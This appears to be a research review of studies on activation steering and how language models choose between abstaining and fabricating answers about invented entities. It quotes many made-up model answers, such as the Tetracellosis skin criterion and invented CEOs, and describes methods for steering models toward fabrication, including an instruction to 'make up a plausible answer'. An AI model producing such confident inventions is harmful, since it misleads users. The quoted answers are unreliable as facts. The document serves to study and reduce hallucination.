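The only example of steering turning an abstention into a fabrication involves the made-up word "chorkle". Without steering, Llama said the word had no established definition. At α = 1, it defined a chorkle as an involuntary noise between a chuckle and a snort. However, in another example from the same paper, the unsteered model defined the word as a mixture of a chuckle and a gurgle. Llama was apparently close to the boundary between answering and abstaining, so a little steering could be enough to make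 it answer.

### How the answers change with α

Across the categories, fabrication fell as α became more negative. It rose at positive values of α, then declined at the highest ones. The researchers tentatively attribute this decline to noise.

Answers about real entities changed less. At moderate strengths, Llama mostly still gave information about them, but at extreme strengths it failed to recall them. The researchers conclude that factual answering is more robust to steering than fabrication is. However, their real entities include Marie Curie and Leonardo da Vinci, and a model might fail to recall less famous entities at lower strengths.

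The language model that judged the responses agreed with human labels 95% of the time. Its instructions ask whether a response contains information on the topic, and this leaves three problems:

- **Accuracy.** The judge does not check whether the information is correct. Unsteered, Llama said that Hangzhou's airport serves over 1.5 million passengers a day, several times the traffic of any airport in the world. A judge with these instructions would accept that as a normal answer about a real place.
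- **Mixed answers.** Llama called "Göteborg Bao'an International Airport" fictional, then estimated that it would serve 10,000 passengers a day if it were real. This response admits ignorance and supplies a number, but the judge has to choose one label.
- **Ordinary words.** Some made-up legal terms have a reasonable reading. Asked about penalties for "preliminary execution failure in contracts", Llama listed real remedies for breach of contract. The judge would probably count this as fabrication.

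Ardoin and colleagues also measured incoherence with a repetition check and a language model that judged whether a person could have written the text. Their sparse direction suppressed fabrication with less incoherence than an ordinary difference of means. Using standard principal components and then removing a quarter of the vector's values worked about as well.

All of these measurements used α between −16 and −8, which steers the model away from fabrication. They do not show how much text breaks down when the model is steered toward fabrication, so the proposed explanation for the decline at high α remains untested. The researchers also did not compare their direction with random ones of the same length.

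Steering also worked on other models. In Qwen2.5-14B, it had a larger effect and did less harm to answers about real entities than in Qwen2.5-7B. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that larger models represent fabrication more distinctly, although two sizes of one model are weak evidence for a trend. Steering also changed fabrication in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention heads. In that model, only the direction from the protein questions worked well on other categories.

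### Which way does the direction point?

In Gemma-4-12B, steering toward familiar names eliminated abstention, and steering toward unfamiliar names increased it. Ardoin and colleagues seem to report the reverse. They label the answer that denied the disorder's existence "retrieval-steered", which implies that steering toward real entities made Llama abstain.

Their formulas do not settle the question because the equation and the pseudocode subtract the two averages in opposite orders, and neither shows which group is positive.

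If the label is right, the difference might arise because Llama often fabricates when given a made-up name. Its average activation for those names therefore reflects both the unfamiliarity of the name and the fabrication about to follow, so adding that average could encourage fabrication. A cleaner experiment would use only made-up names and compare cases where the model fabricated with cases where it abstained.

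### Removing 200 latents from Qwen3.6-27B

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino tried to improve abstention in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model trained for reasoning, but produced more fabrication instead. The paper looked for the recognition latents of Ferrando and colleagues and aimed to use them for calibration, meaning that the model abstains when it lacks knowledge and answers when it has it.

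The best latent, in layer 31, separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. Two simpler methods scored higher on the same task, with 0.859 for a difference of means and 0.887 for a logistic regression probe. Steering with the latent had no effect on calibration.

Vicentino then ablated 200 latents at once, about 0.3% of the SAE's total. The effect was four to eight standard deviations away from that of random sets of 200. Claude graded the answers about known entities as worse after the ablation, which weakens what looked like strong evidence of a mechanism for abstention.

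| Answers about known entities | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 62% | 77% |
| Correct | 8% | 0% |
| Neither (by subtraction) | 30% | 23% |

Wrong answers rose by 15 points. On net, 8 of those points came from correct answers, which fell to zero, and 7 came from the remaining responses, presumably mostly abstentions. Vicentino concludes that the ablation induces hallucination and does not improve calibration.

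Even before steering, Qwen got only 8% of answers right about entities it supposedly knew. Perhaps the questions asked for obscure details, the grading was strict, or the "known" label did not fit this model. Because most of its answers were already wrong, the experiment does not show steering making a reliable model unreliable.

The drop in correct answers from 8% to zero could also involve only one answer. The percentages would fit a test of 100 questions, but also a test of 13, with wrong answers rising from 8 to 10 and correct ones falling from 1 to 0.

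### What random controls can rule out

A random control tests whether an effect depends on which latents the researchers changed, but it can't show what the effect is. Vicentino's result passed the statistical test, but it took reading the answers to find that the model was fabricating more.

Random sets can also be too weak a baseline. If researchers draw 200 latents from the whole SAE, most of them may already be at zero. Ablating those latents changes nothing, so nearly any set of active latents will have a larger effect than the random set.

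*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses a fairer comparison. The researchers ablated 26 latents associated with a model correcting itself partway through an answer. As controls, they ablated three random sets of latents that were active about as often and as strongly, using the same prompts and random seeds. Only the targeted ablation reduced self-correction.

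Even a well-matched control can miss general damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three features together and found that the model's answers to unrelated tasks became placeholder text. Suppressing one feature at a time with the same coefficient left those answers intact, as did random directions that disturbed the residual stream by the same amount. The pattern held in all three models they tested.

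The ablation in Qwen could have done similar damage. The model lost every correct answer, which might mean that it stopped using its knowledge of the entities or that it became worse at everything. A test on unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic, would help tell these two explanations apart.

A steady response to α is also weak evidence, because larger pushes often have larger effects, whatever the direction. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered individual SAE features on multiple-choice questions at one, two and four times each feature's standard deviation, and measured how far each push shifted the model's preference among the answers. The shift grew at every step in 51.8% of cases for features selected as relevant, and in 46.6% for random active features.

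Steering Vicentino's single latent had no effect, and this result is also hard to interpret. *Many Are My Names* (2026) argues that ablating one latent can understate its role, because others may carry the same information. On this view, steering should still work, since it adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies. The latent may have detected recognition without controlling abstention, or the steering may have been too weak.

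### Hallucination as a character trait

Other researchers treat hallucination as a character trait, like humour or flattery, and build a direction from instructions instead of made-up names. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, define the trait as fabricating facts or details to seem more knowledgeable or confident. They applied the following method to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

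1. Write five instructions that encourage fabrication and five that discourage it. One tells the model to "make up a plausible answer rather than admitting uncertainty". Its counterpart tells the model to acknowledge its limits.
2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under each instruction, for 200 responses in total.
3. Average the residual stream over the tokens of each response, and subtract the average for the discouraging instructions from the average for the encouraging ones.
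4. Add a multiple of the result at every token of the answer to a new question.

This differs from the method of Ardoin and colleagues in what the two groups share.

| | Ardoin and colleagues | Izawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both groups | The kind of question | The questions themselves |
| Different between groups | Whether the entity is real | Whether the instruction encourages fabrication |
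| Where they record activations | Last token before the response | All tokens of the response |

Because the questions are identical, familiarity with the topic should largely cancel out. But the resulting direction also contains other traits specified in the instructions. One instruction is to give specific details even if the model has to invent them, another is to include precise-sounding dates and statistics, and another is to use an authoritative tone. If a model steered this way sounds confident and detailed, the instructions may be the reason, so its answers are poor evidence of how fabrication normally sounds.

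Without a list of correct answers, the language model GPT-4.1-mini scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. Three people checked the scores by choosing the more hallucinatory response in each of ten pairs, and they agreed with GPT-4.1-mini in 27 of 30 choices. The comparisons were easy because each pair contained one response scored above 80 and one scored between 10 and 30.

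In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used a similar method to steer Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including hallucination, personality traits and imitations of famous people. The hallucination score was more than 60 points higher with steering than with a prompt that simply assigned the model the role. Across all the misaligned behaviours, the average score was 71.3 with steering and 69.4 with prompting, so hallucination responded unusually well to steering.

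However, Bas and Novak treated refusals as missing data, so the score is not a fabrication rate. If the judge classed "I don't know" as a refusal, a model that abstained on half the questions and fabricated answers to the rest could still score close to 100.

### Fabrication and broken text

Stronger steering increases fabrication only up to a point. Bas and Novak tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that trait scores typically rose, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell. Coherence and relevance dropped as the coefficient increased. Averaged over all 50 behaviours, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance was 44.0 and around 80, respectively.

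Izawa and colleagues found that, for all six traits they studied, coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when they amplified the trait than when they suppressed it. They suggest that amplification moves the model further from the kind of text it normally writes. If the same is true of the direction Ardoin and colleagues used, the incoherence they measured when steering away from fabrication would underestimate the incoherence caused by steering toward it.

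Common benchmarks can fail to show this damage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores stayed within 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even when the model's written answers had badly degraded. This exception suggests that the hallucination direction interferes with factual answers as well as style. Perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, was also an unreliable sign of damage.

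The measures of text quality are less reliable for hallucination because they can penalise it directly. The coherence judge's instructions describe a perfect answer as one that "contains no hallucinations or other signs of confusion", although they tell it not to judge correctness. Bas and Novak's relevance score also penalises hallucinations. A well-written fabrication could lose points on either scale, so some of the apparent loss of quality may reflect the fabrication itself.

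Where researchers add the direction also affects how much coherent fabrication they get. Izawa and colleagues calculated the average trait score each method could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the hallucination direction to the residual stream after an MLP gave a score of 26.4, while adding it after the attention heads but before the MLP gave 56.3.

In Qwen2.5-7B, steering three attention heads reached 69.0, compared with 61.7 for steering the output of all the heads in the layer. The same three heads contributed strongly to all six traits, including humour and passion. This direction may therefore partly change a general manner of speaking, which would help explain why it can produce assured answers without supplying facts.

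### Steering does not supply missing knowledge

Bas and Novak found that steering did poorly on behaviours that depend on specific knowledge. On imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4, while prompting the same model scored 89.1. Steering could make the model more likely to invent answers, but it was a poor way to supply biographical facts.

Steering away from hallucination has a similar limit. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models along directions from hallucination probes, using both signs, strengths of up to three standard deviations and two choices of layer. No combination turned a wrong answer into a correct one.

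In *Persona-Vector Routing*, Imran and Chatterjee got more correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B by steering it away from the hallucination trait. They first measured how far the activation at the end of a prompt pointed along the trait direction, and used a classifier to estimate the risk of hallucination. They then steered only the high-risk prompts. Llama's accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark rose from 38.6% to 51.2%, and Mistral-7B improved by less.

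TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, where a model may have learned both the truth and a popular falsehood. Steering can then shift the model from one to the other. Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder has no true symptoms for the model to recover, so the best steering can do is make it abstain.

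## Are the invented names and facts plausible?

A made-up answer can be plausible in three senses: it is the right type of thing for the question, it names something that exists, or a reader would believe it. A plausible filler meets the first two. These answers, all from unsteered models, show that an answer can be plausible in one sense but not in another.

| Question | Model's answer | Right type? | Exists? | Believable? |
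|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which constellation is Bolo-03459 in? (a made-up star) | Scorpius | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems? (a made-up firm) | Golan Vekstein | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which company developed the iISO flash shoe? (a real camera part) | Nike | Yes | Yes | Not to a photographer |
| Which position does this athlete play? | A vice president at Condé Nast | No | Possibly | No |

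### 3,000 questions about made-up things

The examples come from *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), in which Lu, Liu and colleagues studied why models invent answers to some kinds of question and abstain on others. They compared 15 relations, which are types of fact that link a subject to an object, such as a company to its chief executive or a landmark to its country.

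The researchers made up 200 subjects for each relation, giving 3,000 questions in a benchmark they call SyntHal. They built the names by combining parts from ChatGPT-generated lists, which they had checked by hand. They then searched Wikipedia and Wikidata for matches and found only five possible ones, all superhero names such as "Captain Lake". Some of the personal names, such as Emily Brown, surely belong to real people, but the questions don't identify any of them.

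The researchers put the questions to the chat versions of Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and told them to answer in a single short phrase. They did not steer the models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each response as a refusal or a hallucination. Any specific value, even a hedged guess, counted as a hallucination. The labels matched human judgement on all 200 responses the researchers checked.

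Lu and colleagues suspected that models hallucinate more on relations with a simple internal structure. If roughly the same transformation maps every landmark to its country, the model can apply it to an unfamiliar landmark and still produce a country. Without such a transformation, the model needs facts about the particular subject, and it may be more likely to abstain when it has none.

### How the researchers measured a relation's structure

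The researchers used real facts to give each relation a score, called Δcos, in three steps:

1. **Record the vectors.** For a fact such as "the Eiffel Tower is in France", they recorded the subject's vector s in a middle layer of the model and the object's vector o in a late layer.
2. **Fit a map.** Using three quarters of the facts, they looked for a matrix W and a fixed vector b that turn subjects into objects: ô = Ws + b. This is an affine map, meaning a linear transformation plus a constant shift.
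3. **Test the map.** On the remaining facts, they measured how much closer the predicted vector ô was to the true object than the subject's own vector had been.

They measured closeness by the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

For a made-up example in two dimensions, suppose W halves every number and b = (1, 4). A landmark with s = (4, 0) gives ô = (2, 0) + (1, 4) = (3, 4). If the vector for its country is o = (0, 5), then cos(s, o) = 0 and cos(ô, o) = 20/25 = 0.8, so the map raises the cosine by 0.8. If it raises the cosine by 0.6 for a second landmark, the relation's Δcos is 0.7.

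For an unfamiliar landmark with vector (2, 2), the same map predicts (1, 1) + (1, 4) = (2, 5), which has a cosine of about 0.93 with the country above. Most of that prediction comes from the constant shift, so even a meaningless name ends up near a country.

In the published examples, the score was 0.94 for a landmark's country, 0.92 for a star's constellation, 0.69 for a person's father and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

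To check whether such maps resemble what the model does, the researchers fitted another map to the model's final state before it answers. On facts where the model's first token was correct, this map produced the same token 53% to 56% of the time, compared with about 20% for always choosing the relation's most common first token. Relations with a high Δcos also did well on this test.

### Simple relations bring more hallucinations

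Relations with a higher Δcos tended to have higher hallucination rates in all four models. The correlation was 0.58 in Llama, 0.60 in Qwen, 0.66 in Gemma and 0.84 in Mistral, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. It was also 0.58 in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion parameters, so the pattern isn't limited to small models.

Each correlation is based on only 15 relations and is very uncertain. For Gemma, the 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.95. The positive sign does not depend on any single relation, because the correlation stayed positive in every model whichever one the researchers left out.

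The hallucination rates themselves depended heavily on the instruction.

| Model | "Answer with a single short phrase" | No instruction | "Answer the question only if you know the answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

Without an instruction, the correlation held in Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, but Llama hallucinated too rarely to show any pattern. Most of the models also hallucinated too rarely under the third instruction. The results are therefore better evidence of which questions lead a model to invent an answer than of how often it does so in ordinary use.

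### When a wrong answer names a real thing

The SyntHal test counted made-up answers without checking whether they named real things. Lu and colleagues checked this for questions about real subjects. They collected 13,960 answers that differed from the reference answer and had a language model with web search judge whether each was a plausible filler. It judged 80.9% plausible overall, with little difference between the four models that gave the answers.

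The share of fillers rose with Δcos (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). Correlations were similar, from 0.73 to 0.76, in a second check based only on whether each value was publicly known, without using the reference answers.

This is probably because some types of answer leave little room for invention. There are only 88 official constellations and about 200 countries, so nearly any answer of those types is a real one, as with birthdays. Examples are "Scorpius" for the star Bolo-03459 and "United States" for the made-up landmark Tedoso Hall. With personal names, a model can combine first names and surnames freely. For example, it named the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father as "Salomon Menuhin", although he was called Moshe. The surname makes the answer believable, but the judge found no publicly known person of that name.

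Lu and colleagues describe such inventions as answers of the wrong type. This description combines two different failures, because "Salomon Menuhin" is clearly a man's name, while a job at Condé Nast is not a playing position. The 19% of answers that failed the test include both kinds, and the reported rates don't separate them.

The 81% figure may also be too high for answers that are actually wrong. The reference data lists one answer per question, but a person can have several occupations and a company can change its chief executive. A valid answer missing from the data would have counted as a hallucination, and then probably as a plausible filler.

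When the models answered questions about real subjects, a high Δcos also went with more correct answers. The structure that helps a model learn which country a landmark is in may also help it make up a country for a landmark that doesn't exist.

### Could it just be the number of possible answers?

A relation with few possible answers is easy to guess at and may also be easy to fit with a single map. If so, Δcos could predict hallucination even if the model doesn't use the map to answer.

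Lu and colleagues tested this by measuring the range of answers to each relation in their real data. One measure was the effective number of answers, which gives less weight to rare ones. Four equally common answers count as 4, but if one accounts for 97% of cases and the others for 1% each, they count as about 1.2. The researchers then tested how well each measure explained the hallucination rates on SyntHal, with and without Δcos. All the figures allow for differences between the models.

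| Measure of the range of answers | Variation explained without Δcos | With Δcos added |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer | 51.6% | 64.6% |
| Number of different answers | 58.3% | 64.6% |
| Effective number of answers | 61.4% | 64.6% |

Adding Δcos to the weakest measure explained much more of the variation, but adding it to the effective number of answers explained only about three percentage points more, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The result for plausible fillers was similar (p = 0.05). The paper emphasizes that Δcos remained highly significant after controlling for both the most common answer's share and the evenness of the distribution. But those two measures together explained only 51.6% of the variation, less than the effective number of answers did, so they were a weaker control.

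The p-values may also be too low, because the analysis treats 60 combinations of model and relation as separate observations when they cover only 15 relations. But having few possible answers may help give a relation its simple structure, and controlling for the number of answers would then remove some of the effect under study. With so few relations, the two explanations are hard to separate.

Other controls weakened the original explanation less. The correlation between Δcos and hallucination stayed between 0.67 and 0.70 after the researchers controlled for question length, or for how real or fictional the made-up names looked.

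Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of the proposed mechanism. They fitted the maps to real subjects and never applied them to the made-up ones, so they don't know whether the map for constellations would turn Bolo-03459 into Scorpius. They also didn't test whether changing something inside the models would change the answers.

### Building a definition from a made-up word

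When a question asks for an explanation instead of a name, the model can base its answer on the made-up word itself. Ardoin and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, without steering, for the diagnostic criterion for "Tetracellosis", a disease that does not exist. The model called it a rare congenital disorder in which the epidermis, the outer part of the skin, has four layers of cells, with the extra layer forming between the basal and spinous layers.

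The answer closely follows the parts of the word. "Tetra-" means four, "cell" suggests layers of cells, and "-osis" is a common ending for diseases. The basal and spinous layers in the answer are also real. Most readers would have no reason to doubt it, but a dermatologist would, because the epidermis normally has four layers over most of the body and the criterion would therefore fit healthy skin.

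Other unsteered answers from the same model also seem to draw on parts of words or on real words with similar spellings.

| Made-up word | Likely source | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorosylase | "chlorophyll" and "-ase", an ending for enzymes | An enzyme that splits chlorophyll into chlorophyll a and chlorophyll b |
| Périton (French) | "péritoine", the lining of the abdomen | "Abdomen" |
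| Petiton (French) | "pétition" | A petition or plea |

A biologist would notice that the answer about chlorosylase is wrong, because chlorophyll a and b are separate pigments, not halves of one molecule. Llama's steered definition of "chorkle", a noise between a chuckle and a snort, may also have come from a real word, "chortle", which Lewis Carroll probably made by blending "chuckle" and "snort". These sources are guesses from the wording, because nobody traced how the model produced the answers.

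### Real facts under made-up names

Some unsteered answers connected the made-up name to something real. Llama described "chlorokinase" as the enzyme that combines carbon dioxide with a sugar in photosynthesis, but that enzyme is called rubisco. Llama gave "Epstein-Helmuth vaccine" as another name for BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine. It also described the made-up Thibault Ricard as the chef of La Vague d'Or, a real restaurant in Saint-Tropez that has a different chef.

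A single label can't describe an answer well when it mixes real and invented details. The restaurant exists, but Ricard and the link between them are made up, so a reader who looked up only the restaurant would become more convinced of the answer. The plausible-filler test works on SyntHal-style questions because each answer is a short phrase with one value to look up. For a biography or a medical explanation, researchers would have to check each claim and the connections between claims.

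### Would people believe the answers?

A search can often show whether a name exists, but how believable it is depends on the reader. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people evaluate ordinary chatbots' answers, found that evaluators became worse at recognising errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. People also tended to overestimate the reliability of longer answers, even when these were less accurate. If that holds for fabrications, a detailed account of Tetracellosis may convince more people than a one-line answer.

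Researchers have to ask people whether an invented chief executive is believable, because language models are a poor substitute for human readers. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of misinformation, a model judged whether generated texts seemed trustworthy, and its scores correlated at only 0.22 with people's ratings of 180 of the texts. In a separate test, two people compared pairs in which the model had accepted one text and rejected the other. They agreed on which text they preferred in 46 pairs and chose the accepted one in 29, which is not clearly better than chance.

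### Nobody seems to have scored steered fabrications this way

No published study appears to have systematically checked whether the things named in steered models' made-up answers exist, or whether readers believe those answers. Several studies measure something similar.

- Brzezinka screened Gemma-4-12B's steered biographies only for empty, repetitive, non-Polish or scrambled text, and notes that passing these tests doesn't make a text factual.
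- Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, steered Llama-3.2-1B from always refusing questions about 15 made-up entities to fabricating answers to 80% of them. They counted refusals and fabrications, not what the model invented.
- Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, steered two OLMo-2 models toward hallucination and three other faults. They scored the responses for how strongly they showed the fault, how coherent they were and how much they varied. They also tested whether the responses were useful for training a detector.

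The steering method could affect whether the model's made-up answers name real things. Galeone and colleagues built their direction partly from the model's output weights for "Paris" and "Tokyo", which they treated as typical of confident answers. Steering toward fabrication with this direction therefore also steers the model toward the names of two real cities. A high share of real places in its answers would be weak evidence about fabrication in general.

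Deshpande and colleagues found that responses became less varied as steering grew stronger. They measured variety in wording, not in the facts, but repeated facts could make the fabrications less believable as a group. For example, the invented name Golan Vekstein is believable for one company's chief executive but not for ten companies' chief executives. Scoring each answer separately would miss this repetition.

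The published examples of steered answers contain some real details. Asked about the made-up celebrity Alejandro Chavez, Llama 3 8B described a Mexican actor both with and without steering toward fabrication. Both answers credited him with roles in two real television series, and steering only replaced one of the series with another. For the made-up protein "actomorphin", steering changed the model's description from an anti-inflammatory hormone fragment to a hormone that regulates muscles, perhaps because the name resembles "actin", a muscle protein. Ardoin and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such answers are.

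The results from SyntHal suggest that steering might lower the share of real names. Unsteered models abstain more on relations such as chief executives, where they also tend to invent names. Suppose a model always names real constellations but invents every chief executive, and it gets 100 questions about each. If it answers 90 constellation questions and 30 executive questions without steering, 75% of its answers name real things. If steering makes it answer all 200, the share falls to 50%, even though the model is no worse at either kind of question. Researchers could test this by steering a model on SyntHal and looking up every name it gives.

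## Why does a fabricated answer stay fluent and confident?

A model steered toward fabrication can invent a career for a person who never existed, in correct grammar and without a hedge. The likely explanation has four steps:

1. A model learns to write fluent sentences whether or not it learns a particular fact, so missing knowledge does not damage its language.
2. A moderate push along a steering direction changes whether the model answers, and leaves its ability to write sentences largely intact.
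3. The first words of the response commit the model to answering.
4. The rest of the response continues in the style of a factual answer, because text with that kind of opening usually does.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. A mathematical argument supports step 1. The clearest support for step 2 is Brzezinka's experiment on Gemma-4-12B, in which steering removed every abstention and left the answers coherent. Stronger steering, however, makes the text incoherent. Experiments on unsteered models support step 3, while step 4 is mostly inference.

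### Grammar has patterns and birthdays do not

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave fluent but wrong answers (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT said that one common meaning was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude named the Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund, whose initials don't match, and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange.

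The paper traces this to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly, so a model can learn them and apply them to new sentences. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so learning a thousand of them does not help a model work out one that was not in its training text.

To make this precise, the researchers compare writing statements with judging them. Suppose a model has to sort a mixture of valid statements and random errors, half of each. It can do this by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above some threshold. A model that rarely generated errors would therefore also be good at sorting. Where sorting is impossible, errors in generation are unavoidable:

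generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so V/E is tiny.

For facts with no pattern, the hallucination rate must be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula subtracts some small terms, which lowers this minimum to about 19% for a perfectly calibrated model with a billion training examples.

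This result applies to models that have only been pretrained. Later training can teach a model to abstain, and steering toward fabrication may partly undo that training while leaving the language skills from pretraining in place. Claude 3.5 Haiku's behavior fits this idea, since it guessed Michael Batkin's sport in plain text but abstained in chat format.

### Measuring the lean toward answering

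Nguyen and colleagues studied how a model chooses between answering and abstaining, using ten chat models from five families with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a raw score. The researchers identified 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "I" (as in "I don't know"). Every other token counts as the start of an answer. The margin compares the strongest token of each type:

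Δ = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

The margin is the score of the best answering token minus the score of the best abstaining token, so a positive margin means the model leans toward answering. Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on one question with no known answer, and it answered. Models exponentiate scores to get probabilities, so this margin made the best answering token e^3.25, or about 26, times as likely as the best abstaining token.

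Steering could turn an abstention into a fluent fabrication by raising the margin above zero. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a question about Wilson Brown has a margin of −2 and that each unit of α raises it by 0.5. At α = 3 the margin is −0.5 and the model still abstains, but at α = 5 it is +0.5 and the model starts an answer. If steering raises the scores of all the answering tokens by similar amounts, their order stays the same, and the model opens with the same well-formed phrase it would have used for a real player. This last step is a guess, because Nguyen and colleagues did not steer along a fabrication direction.

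In the unsteered tests, the sign of the margin matched the full response in 97.6% of cases. Most exceptions began as answers and reversed partway through.

### Questions that nobody could answer

The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Averaging their results over the ten models gives these error rates, judged by the sign of the margin:

| Benchmark | Why some questions have no answer | Leans toward answering an unanswerable question | Leans toward abstaining on an answerable one |
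|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Unsolved problem or future event | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage supplied does not support an answer | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | A document needed for the answer is missing | 10% | 42% |
| Average | | 27% | 29% |

The models answered when they should have abstained about as often as they abstained when they should have answered, so they were not simply biased toward answering. On MuSiQue, they abstained far too often.

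Most of these questions ask about things that nobody knows or that a supplied text leaves out, and few ask about made-up names, as the Wilson Brown question does. The results apply to invented people only if the same parts of the model also handle unfamiliar names.

An answer to an unanswerable question is also not always fabricated. In one of the paper's two case studies, the question was whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis. Llama 3B replied that data sharing and patient engagement can, which is reasonable. In the other, a passage said that many of Labour's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament, and the question was whose key figures had. Ministral 3B replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." This corrects the question's false premise but still counts as an unsupported answer.

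### Finding the components behind the margin

Because the final residual stream is a sum, the margin is one too:

Δ = constant + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ

Each v is the push from one component (an attention head or an MLP), positive toward answering and negative toward abstaining. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They then followed three steps:

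1. Train the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Add pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stay open count as answer-promoting.
3. Return to the gates from step 1 and add pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stay closed count as abstention-promoting.

The researchers call these components the Commit-Abstain Circuit. Across models, it contains a median of 5.2% of the heads and MLPs, ranging from 2.0% in Gemma 3 12B to 11.8% in Gemma 3 4B.

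The labels can mislead because they depend on how a component's push differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not on which way it pushes. The paper gives the first example below, and the second follows from the same rule.

| Average push on answerable questions | Average push on unanswerable questions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +1.5 | Abstention-promoting |
| −0.5 | −3.0 | Answer-promoting |

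The first component always pushes toward answering. It gets the "abstention-promoting" label because it pushes harder on unanswerable questions, where closing its gate helps the model abstain. The second always pushes toward abstaining, and closing its gate would do the most harm on questions where the model should abstain.

### Early pushes and late corrections

In all ten models, pushes toward answering accumulated through the early and middle layers, whether the model went on to answer or to abstain. The two cases separated only about 80% of the way through the layers. When the model abstained, the total then fell sharply below zero. When it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through and then fell too little to change the outcome.

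The positions of the components fit this pattern. By 60% of the way through the layers, answer-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones in every model, and two models had no abstention-promoting components by then.

The question about multiple sclerosis shows how one early contribution can dominate the margin. An MLP in layer 19 of Llama 3B added 8.27, and MLPs in layers 21 and 27 then subtracted 2.29 and 2.73. With all other contributions included, the final margin was +7.94.

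The late corrections fail because they are too small. Their timing alone doesn't make them fail, since order makes no difference to a sum, so pushes of +8 and −5 give +3 in either order. Timing could still contribute to their small size, because a signal that emerges near the end has few layers left in which other components can strengthen it, but the experiments do not test that.

### Amplifying the components

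Nguyen and colleagues then multiplied the components' outputs by up to three. They call answering an unanswerable question "false commitment" and abstaining on an answerable one "false abstention". The starting rates differ slightly from the earlier averages because these tests used only the held-out questions.

| Change | False commitment | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
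| Amplify answer-promoting components | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Amplify abstention-promoting components | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Modest changes to a small part of the model therefore shift the choice between answering and abstaining in either direction. This supports part of step 2, but the test measured only the margin, not how fluent the resulting answers would be.

The researchers also multiplied the components' outputs by up to 1,000. Amplifying the answer-promoting components this much almost eliminated false abstention, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones this much did little to reduce false commitment. In Qwen 3.5 4B, for example, false commitment fell from 38% to 15% at three times the normal strength but returned to 38% at 1,000 times.

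The proposed explanation involves normalisation, in which the model rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it. After rescaling, a hugely amplified output dominates the stream, so the test shows what that output does alone. On this view, answer-promoting outputs are enough to make the model answer, while abstention-promoting outputs work only in combination with other information.

Alternatively, the definition of the margin alone could produce both results at extreme strengths. Only 17 tokens count as the start of an abstention, so a badly damaged model that opens with a random fragment will almost always count as answering.

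### Removing answer-promoting parts also produced answers

Removing the abstention-promoting components changed 17.1% of the test questions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% from answering to abstaining. Removing the answer-promoting components also made the models answer more, when it should have made them abstain more. It changed 31.7% of questions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. In Llama 8B, it changed 60% to answering and none to abstaining.

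Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the answer-promoting components help the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Removing them lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with about 0.07 for the same number of random components. In Qwen 3.5 4B it fell from 0.73 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

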